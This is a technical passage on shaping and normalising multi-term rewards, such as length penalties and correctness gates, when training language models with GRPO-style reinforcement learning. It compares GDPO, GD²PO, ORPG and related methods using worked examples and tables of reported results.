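The starting potential is the same for every response to a prompt, but the final potential may differ. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped totals are 1,000 and 110, so the end state with no reward scores higher. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends fixes this.

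A penalty of $\lambda$ per token corresponds to a potential of $-\lambda$ times the number of tokens written. At the end of a response of length $\ell$, that potential is $-\lambda\ell$. Setting this final value to zero would cancel the whole penalty on the last token, so length would no longer affect the total.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, propose a potential based on the predicted remaining length, with a final value of zero. It could give the model feedback during a response on whether it is getting closer to finishing, without making short responses worth more overall. They haven't trained a model this way. The potential would have no effect with GRPO's usual single score per response, because every rollout in the group would receive the same extra amount and subtracting the mean would remove it.

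A gated length penalty can also change the best policy. Suppose a model can guess in 100 tokens and be right 50% of the time, or work for 6,000 tokens and be right 60% of the time. With a penalty of 0.3 × length/8,000 on every answer, the average reward is 0.496 for guessing and 0.375 for working. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, guessing still has the higher average reward, 0.498 compared with 0.465.

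The gate limits how much accuracy the penalty can remove. If the penalty takes at most a fraction $\lambda$ of a correct answer's reward, the policy with the highest average reward keeps at least $1-\lambda$ times the best achievable accuracy on each problem. Without the gate, that policy's accuracy can be lower than the best achievable by up to $\lambda$ in absolute terms. On a problem that the model could solve 20% of the time, a gated penalty of 0.3 leaves an accuracy of at least 14%, while an ungated one can reduce it to zero. This bound applies to maximising average reward, and GRPO's normalisation can still push a model's accuracy below it.

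## Weighting, normalising and reconciling the terms during the update

A gate changes the reward a rollout earns, but a developer can also leave the rewards as they are and change how the training program turns them into an update. The program can scale each term before adding it to the others, give less weight to terms the model has nearly mastered, drop rollouts whose terms disagree, or compute a separate gradient for each term and combine the gradients.

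### Signal collapse and per-term normalisation

When a reward has two binary terms and one of the two rollouts in a group satisfies neither, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of −1 and the other +1, whether the other satisfies one term or both. This is signal collapse. Liu and colleagues argue that a rollout should be reinforced more strongly for satisfying both terms than for satisfying only one.

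Their method, GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), normalises each term within the group before adding the terms up:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}$$

Totals of 0 and 1 still produce advantages of −1 and +1, but totals of 0 and 2 now produce −2 and +2. The program then divides every advantage by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that adding terms doesn't make the updates larger. Without this division, some runs failed to converge.

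Signal collapse can also happen between rollouts in the same group. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that GRPO's advantage depends on a rollout's scores only through their weighted sum, so a short wrong answer and a long correct one can get the same advantage. This isn't always a fault, because two rollouts with the same sum are equally good if the weights reflect how much the developer values each term. If the developer prefers one of them, the weights are wrong.

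GDPO doesn't always break such ties either. In a plain-language summary for the ICML conference, Liu and colleagues give the example of an accurate but verbose response and a brief but wrong one. In a group of these two, each response has a normalised score of +1 on one term and −1 on the other, so with equal weights both advantages are zero. The paper has a similar example, in which three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one term and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. It reports non-zero advantages for them, but the normalised scores on the two terms are exact opposites and cancel out.

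A term's influence under GRPO is its weight times its spread, but under GDPO it is the weight alone, as long as the term varies within the group. GDPO therefore gives the developer back some control over a length penalty in groups where every answer is wrong.

The table uses the two groups of four from earlier, with a penalty of 0.3 × length/8,000. It also includes CorrGRPO, the normalisation that Hu and colleagues propose, which divides the centred total by the square root of the sum of all correlations between terms, counting each varying term's correlation with itself as 1. If only length varies, the divisor is 1, so the penalty keeps its small weight. The methods use different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

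| Method | Correct answer of 6,000 tokens, mixed group | Wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, all-wrong group |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.83 | +1.26 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | +0.41 | +0.08 |
| CorrGRPO | +0.33 | +0.08 |
| GDPO, length weight 0.3 | +0.64 | +0.38 |
| GDPO, length weight 1 | −0.21 | +1.26 |

The ranking check on raw rewards isn't enough under GDPO. With a weight of 1, the raw reward ranks every correct answer of up to 8,000 tokens at least as high as any wrong one. Yet in the same mixed group, GDPO makes the long correct answer less likely and gives the wrong answer of 1,000 tokens an advantage of +0.21. With a weight of 0.3, GDPO reinforces the long correct answer more than the short wrong one, which GRPO does not. A developer who switches from GRPO therefore has to choose the weights again.

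### GDPO on tool calling and mathematics

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models to call tools. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. Each run took 100 steps, with groups of four. The table gives averages over five runs of the 1.5B model on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-calling benchmark.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
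|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

On the 3B model, GDPO's lead was smaller, with accuracy of 40.9% against 39.2% and correct format in 82.2% of responses against 81.6%.

The 0% is a reason for caution when removing the division by the standard deviation to weaken a length term. Without the division, a group that differs only in format has advantages of about 0.5, while a group split evenly between the best and worst correctness scores can have advantages of up to 3. Format probably had too little influence to improve, though that alone doesn't explain why it fell below its starting level. It would be sensible to put the terms on similar scales before removing the division.

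Liu and colleagues trained three models on mathematics for 500 steps, with groups of 16 responses. A response received one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, so a short wrong answer scored the same as a long correct one. As one might expect from that tie, the 1.5B model learned the length limit first. Its length score was nearly perfect within about 100 steps under both methods, while its correctness dipped.

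Correctness recovered further under GDPO. Under GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, followed by the share of responses over 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
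| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on AIME for all three models, but all three ended below their untrained accuracy. Accuracy mostly held up better on easier tests. For example, the 1.5B model rose from 62.0% to 69.0% on AMC problems, and the 7B model's average over five benchmarks rose from 68.0% to 68.8%. The length limit therefore probably caused the AIME losses, since most of the untrained models' AIME responses exceeded it.

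Signal collapse may not have caused GRPO's late decline. Once every response in a group satisfies the length limit, the length term drops out and both methods give the same advantages, apart from the batch scaling. Late in training, they differ mainly in groups where a response is too long. If 1% of responses are too long, about 15% of groups of 16 contain one. These groups might be enough to destabilise GRPO, but the decline could also be due to chance or to differences that arose earlier in the run. Liu and colleagues report repeated runs for tool calling but not for mathematics.

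Another useful comparison would be GRPO with the summed reward divided by the standard deviation of the batch instead of the group, as in the DLER recipe. This would help show whether GDPO's lead comes from normalising each term separately or from the batch scaling.

### Changing the weight and adding a gate

Liu and colleagues then lowered the length weight for the 7B model, keeping the correctness weight at 1. They ran the same sweep with a gated length term, which gave a reward only when the answer was correct. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, followed by the average share of responses longer than 4,000 tokens.

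| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3%, 0.9% | 68.8%, 0.2% | 68.3%, 10.7% | 70.4%, 4.9% |
| 0.75 | 67.8%, 1.0% | 68.7%, 0.5% | 70.0%, 14.6% | 70.4%, 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 68.7%, 0.9% | 68.6%, 0.5% | 70.4%, 17.1% | 70.8%, 12.3% |
| 0.25 | 68.8%, 2.1% | 69.3%, 1.6% | 70.6%, 20.2% | 71.2%, 13.8% |

Without the gate, halving the weight had almost no effect on either measure. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length limit being much easier to satisfy than correctness. The limit being binary probably also matters, because once the model satisfies it completely, the weight no longer has any effect. A smaller weight may therefore only delay the point at which nearly every response fits the limit. AIME accuracy was somewhat more sensitive, rising from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25.

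The gate had a larger effect. With GDPO and a length weight of 1, it raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but the share of overlong AIME responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Correctness dipped much less at the start of training because short wrong answers no longer earned the length reward.

Averaged over the whole table, the gate added 1.6 points of accuracy, while replacing GRPO with GDPO added 0.7. But about 13% of the gated models' answers exceeded the length limit, compared with 1% without the gate, which may account for part of their gain. With the gate, lowering the weight raised the share of answers over the limit more predictably, though under GDPO most of the rise on AIME came in the first step, from 12.3% to 31.9%.

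Per-term normalisation doesn't remove a real trade-off. In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues started with a reward for passing tests and a gated reward for staying within a length limit, then added one for code that runs without errors. Under GDPO, the new term reduced the share of buggy programs on all four benchmarks (from 36.2% to 28.0% on Taco, for example), but the share of tests passed also fell on all four (from 48.4% to 45.1% on Taco). With all three terms, GDPO training gave about the same test pass rate as GRPO, with fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

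### GDPO in other teams' experiments

Several later papers use both GRPO and GDPO as baselines. Researchers have a reason to make their own methods look good, but little reason to favour one baseline over the other. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) and *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (Mao, Zhang et al., 2026), the latter a project with the Chinese retailer JD.com, both test the two baselines on tool calling. The table gives accuracy in percent.

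| Experiment | Models | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAW*, tool calling | 1.5B, 3B | 32.55, 36.27 | 33.82, 35.58 |
| Liu and colleagues (GD²PO), two terms | 1.5B, 3B, 8B | 51.46, 61.24, 57.05 | 50.89, 61.57, 55.44 |
| Liu and colleagues (GD²PO), three terms | 1.5B, 3B, 8B | 47.77, 60.37, 56.92 | 55.34, 60.50, 60.70 |
| Mao and colleagues, tool calling | 4B, 8B | 65.70, 68.61 | 64.60, 68.89 |
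| Hu and colleagues, coding with seven terms | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 25.96, 35.59, 43.29, 47.28 | 25.95, 35.40, 43.41, 48.88 |
| Fang and colleagues, mathematics | 4B | 60.69 | 59.35 |

GDPO has higher accuracy than GRPO in 8 of the 15 comparisons. This leaves out two of Mao and colleagues' models, whose scores were the same before and after GDPO training. GDPO's largest lead, 7.6 points, is over a GRPO baseline whose five runs had a standard deviation of 8 points. GDPO seems worth trying, especially when terms have very different ranges, but these results don't support the claim that it consistently beats GRPO.

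CorrGRPO had the highest average on all four models Hu and colleagues tested, beating GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. It leaves the terms' relative influence within each group unchanged, so its gains must come from changing how much each group counts in the update. The scale of each group's advantages may therefore matter as much as the ranking of rollouts within the group.

### Terms that the model has nearly mastered

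GDPO gives a term the same total influence whether its scores differ by a lot or a little. *SAW* points out that this holds even when a term is nearly mastered and its remaining differences are mostly noise. In a group of four, differences of 0.05 from the average can become normalised scores of 1.41, close to the 1.73 that a lone success gets on a harder term. A rollout that is the only one to succeed on the harder term but is 0.05 below average on the mastered term then gets a combined score of 0.32, less than the 0.84 for a rollout that fails the harder term but is 0.05 above average on the mastered one.

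*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for a single reward. When the program divides by the standard deviation, the minimum noise in a prompt's gradient grows as the variance of its rewards shrinks. All else equal, a variance 100 times smaller makes that minimum 100 times larger.

A length limit can have the same problem. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct, and one of the correct answers is the only one over the limit. With equal weights, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −0.88, the same as each short wrong answer. GDPO distinguishes between them, but it gives the long correct answer −2.87 and each short wrong answer −0.74, so it pushes the correct answer down almost four times as hard. This may help explain why the longest responses kept shrinking under GDPO. It is a poor result for a developer who cares more about correctness than length.

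*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* offers a repair that shrinks a term's weight as its average score approaches the maximum:

$$\tilde w_k=w_k(1-s_k)^\gamma$$

Here $s_k$ is the term's average over the batch, as a fraction of its possible range, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the discount. If the batch has the same averages as the group of 16 and $\gamma$ is 1, the weight on length falls to 0.0625 and the weight on correctness to 0.5. Before batch scaling, the overlong correct answer then gets +0.26 and the short wrong answers get −0.48.

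In mathematics runs with two or three terms, this method achieved higher correctness than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run per setting. Its weakness is that a term's weight stays high if its average levels off well below the maximum. For example, if a third of the answer keys are wrong, correctness can't rise much above 67%, even when the model has nothing left to learn. The discount also doesn't guarantee that the model keeps what it learned earlier, although a term whose average falls regains some of its weight.

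*SAW* weights each term by its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a binary term that the model satisfies with probability $p$, this is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. If 95% of responses have the right format and 5% are correct, format gets 5% of the total weight and correctness 95%. Adding SAW to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy by 0.2 points on the 1.5B model and 1.0 on the 3B model. But the coefficient depends on where the scale starts, so adding 1 to every score changes the weights without changing which responses are better.

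### Dropping rollouts whose terms disagree

GD²PO starts from GDPO's normalised scores and discards rollouts on which they conflict. Its hard filter drops any rollout that is above average on one term and below average on another. The softer filter keeps a rollout if

$$\frac{\left|\sum_k w_kA_{k,i}\right|}{\sum_k|w_kA_{k,i}|}>\tau$$

where $A_{k,i}$ is the rollout's normalised score on term $k$. The ratio is 1 when all the terms agree and 0 when they cancel out completely. The threshold $\tau$ was 0.8 in most of the experiments. The program sets the advantages of dropped rollouts to zero, then multiplies the prompt's update by the fraction of rollouts it kept.

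In the mixed group of four, the 6,000-token correct answer scores +1 on correctness and −1.21 on brevity, so both filters drop it. They also drop the 1,000-token wrong answer, which scores −1 and +1.21. The 2,000-token correct answer and the 5,000-token wrong answer remain, and the prompt's update has half its usual strength. This looks reasonable, because the model still learns to prefer a short correct answer to a long wrong one.

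On a harder problem, the filter can remove the most useful rollouts. Suppose the problem takes long reasoning, so every correct answer in a group is longer than average. The hard filter then drops all the correct answers, along with the short wrong ones. Only the long wrong answers remain, and the update makes them less likely, so the model learns to avoid long attempts.

The filter also has no effect on groups in which every answer is wrong, because their correctness scores are all zero, which it treats as neutral. These groups keep their full strength while mixed groups lose some of theirs. If one reward term favours brevity, GD²PO could therefore strengthen the pressure towards short wrong answers.

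Its published experiments can't show whether this happens, because their length term rewarded longer reasoning, up to 512 words. Nearly every response reached the maximum under all the methods. In the runs with two terms, the hard filter scored 1.3 to 1.7 points higher than the better of GRPO and GDPO on each of three models. Results varied widely between runs, and no gain was much larger than its standard error.

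Liu and colleagues tested how useful the rollouts that the filter would drop are. They ranked each group's rollouts by the softer filter's ratio and trained a 3B model on only one half.

| Rollouts used | Tool-calling accuracy |
|---|---|
| Half with less conflict | 61.84% |
| All (GDPO) | 61.57% |
| Half with more conflict | 60.67% |

They conclude that rollouts with less conflict provide a better signal. The order of the results supports this, but the results span only 1.2 points, less than the standard deviation of 2 points across GDPO's five runs. The half with more conflict was almost as useful as the full set, so there is reason to be cautious about discarding it.

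Sampling more rollouts per prompt may be an alternative to filtering. In a test on helpfulness and safety, the hard filter raised a 7B model's average score from 5.600 to 5.703 with four rollouts per prompt. With eight rollouts, GDPO alone scored 5.698, and the filter raised that only to 5.722. Doubling the rollouts therefore helped almost as much as adding the filter, but it takes more compute.

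*OrderGrad* keeps the terms apart without detecting conflicts. In its test, the correctness term applies only to the two best rollouts in a group and the length penalty only to the two longest. A moderately long correct answer can therefore earn its full correctness reward without any length penalty. The test covered only one pair of terms, so it isn't known how well this works for rewards with many terms.

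### Protecting correctness with gradient projection

The methods so far reduce all the terms to one advantage per rollout. ORPG (Objective-wise Reconciled Policy Gradient), which Fang and colleagues developed, instead computes a separate gradient for each term. If the gradient of a secondary term, $g_b$, conflicts with the correctness gradient, $g_c$, ORPG removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_b=g_b-\frac{\langle g_c,g_b\rangle}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c$$

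This operation is called *projection*. The remaining part of the secondary gradient is perpendicular to the correctness gradient, so a small step along that part does not change correctness.

Take the earlier example with two weights, where the correctness gradient is (1, 2) and the brevity gradient is (2, −2). Their inner product is −2, and the squared norm of the correctness gradient is 5. The projected brevity gradient is therefore

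$$(2,-2)+\tfrac{2}{5}(1,2)=(2.4,-1.2)$$

and adding the correctness gradient gives (3.4, 0.8). The table shows how much a small step with learning rate $\eta$ changes each term.

| Update | Direction | Correctness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 0) | +3η | +6η |
| Projection that protects correctness | (3.4, 0.8) | +5η | +5.2η |
| Projection of both gradients | (3.9, 0.3) | +4.5η | +7.2η |

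Protecting correctness gives it the same gain as if brevity weren't in the reward, even if the brevity gradient is much larger. If the brevity gradient were three times the size, the plain sum would lower correctness by $\eta$, while the protected update would still raise it by $5\eta$. When two terms are equally important, as with helpfulness and safety, ORPG projects both gradients.

ORPG also adjusts gradients that agree, so that a large one doesn't dominate a small one. It computes a second sum after rescaling each gradient to the square root of its norm, and mixes a little of this into the plain sum. The default mixing weight is a quarter of the cosine between the gradients. The result has the same norm as the plain sum.

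This adjustment is small, turning the update by about one degree for gradients with norms of 4 and 1 and a cosine of 0.6. Yet it accounts for most of ORPG's reported gain in helpfulness. Small turns can add up over many updates, but the effect is surprisingly large, so another team should try to reproduce it.

### Where ORPG's gain in mathematics comes from

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps, with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They generated up to 8,192 tokens per response and also scored the same responses cut off at 2,048 and 4,096. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks over three training runs. The last column gives the mean response length at the 8,192-token limit.

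| Training | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 53.7% | 65.5% | 3,165 |
| GRPO | 51.1% | 60.4% | 60.7% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 51.9% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 1,392 |
| GD²PO | 52.3% | 59.8% | 60.3% | 1,456 |
| ORPG | 47.0% | 59.0% | 66.7% | 2,554 |

At the largest token limit, ORPG was the only method that didn't lose accuracy compared with the untrained model, and it still shortened responses by 19%. But its responses were 63% longer than GRPO's, and with a limit of 2,048 tokens, it scored at least 4 points below each of the other three methods. ORPG is therefore the better choice only when the limit leaves room for longer responses.

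ORPG also used a different length signal from the methods it was compared with. It computed length advantages only among correct answers and gave wrong answers none, which has the same effect as a gate. GRPO, GDPO and GD²PO rewarded every short answer, right or wrong. Fang and colleagues also trained versions of ORPG with some parts removed, but all of these kept the restriction to correct answers.

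| Version | Accuracy at 8,192 tokens | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| Full ORPG | 66.7% | 2,554 |
| Without the adjustment for agreeing gradients | 66.2% | 2,448 |
| Without projection | 65.5% | 2,457 |
| Plain sum of the two gradients | 66.0% | 2,400 |

The plain sum achieves 5.4 points of the full method's 6.0-point lead over GRPO, so about 90% of the lead comes from something other than reconciling the gradients. The restriction to correct answers is the most likely source, since a gate also raised accuracy in the GDPO experiments. Clipping each term separately may also contribute. Testing a version of GDPO with the same length advantages would show how much separate gradients add.

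Projection also helps more when the adjustment for agreeing gradients is on, adding 1.2 points compared with 0.1 when it is off. Standard deviations across three runs are 0.1 to 0.6 points, so the smaller gain could easily be zero.

Fang and colleagues logged gradient conflicts only for helpfulness and safety. The mean cosine between those two gradients fell from 0.66 in the first third of training to 0.27 in the last. Conflicts occurred only in the last third, in 19% of updates, so ORPG used projection in about 6.5% of updates overall. They don't report how often ORPG needed projection for mathematics, where correctness had priority.

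The guarantee applies only to a small step along the measured gradients, which are noisy. The optimiser then rescales each weight's change and adds momentum from earlier steps, so the actual step may still lower correctness. The two gradients can also agree overall but conflict on the hardest problems, because each is computed over a whole minibatch.

ORPG needs a backward pass for each term, plus another for any penalty on drifting from the original model. It also has to store the gradients. For a 4B model in 16-bit precision, each gradient takes about 8 GB, spread over the GPUs. In the mathematics run, updating the weights took 474 of the 789 seconds per step, more than twice as long as generating the rollouts. Fang and colleagues don't give times for the other methods, so we don't know how much time ORPG adds.

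Mao and colleagues extend projection to more than two reward terms by ranking them by priority. They used five rewards to train a model to pick out and explain technical terms on product pages. Projection alone raised the completeness of the model's output from 59.6% to 63.6% but lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 61.2%.

As printed, the projection has no effect, because the formula converts the summed gradient into new coordinates and then back without changing any of them. The code may do something else, or the small differences may be due to chance.

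Most of their improvement came from limiting each coordinate of the update. They added instructions to the prompt, such as a reminder to be complete, measured the resulting gradients, and kept the real update within the range of those gradients. This limit alone raised completeness to 90.2% and accuracy to 72.8%. Combining it with projection raised them to 93.4% and 74.6%.

### What each method needs, costs and cannot fix

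When every answer to a problem is wrong, none of these methods can produce a correctness signal. They can only change how strongly the other terms act on that problem.

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower weight | A weight for each term | Trial runs | Under GRPO, groups in which only the secondary term varies |
| No division by the standard deviation | Terms on similar scales | None | A term whose range is too small to affect the update |
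| Gate on correctness | A reliable correctness check | None; responses may be longer | Pressure on length when every answer is correct |
| GDPO | Separate scores and new weights | Almost none | Noise in nearly mastered terms; real trade-offs |
| Discount for mastered terms | Each term's range and batch average | Almost none | A term that can't reach its maximum |
| GD²PO | Normalised scores and a filter | Rollouts generated and then dropped | All-wrong groups; problems where correct answers always conflict with another term |
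| ORPG | Separate gradients and an order of priority | A backward pass and a stored gradient per term | Noisy gradients; conflicts hidden within a batch |
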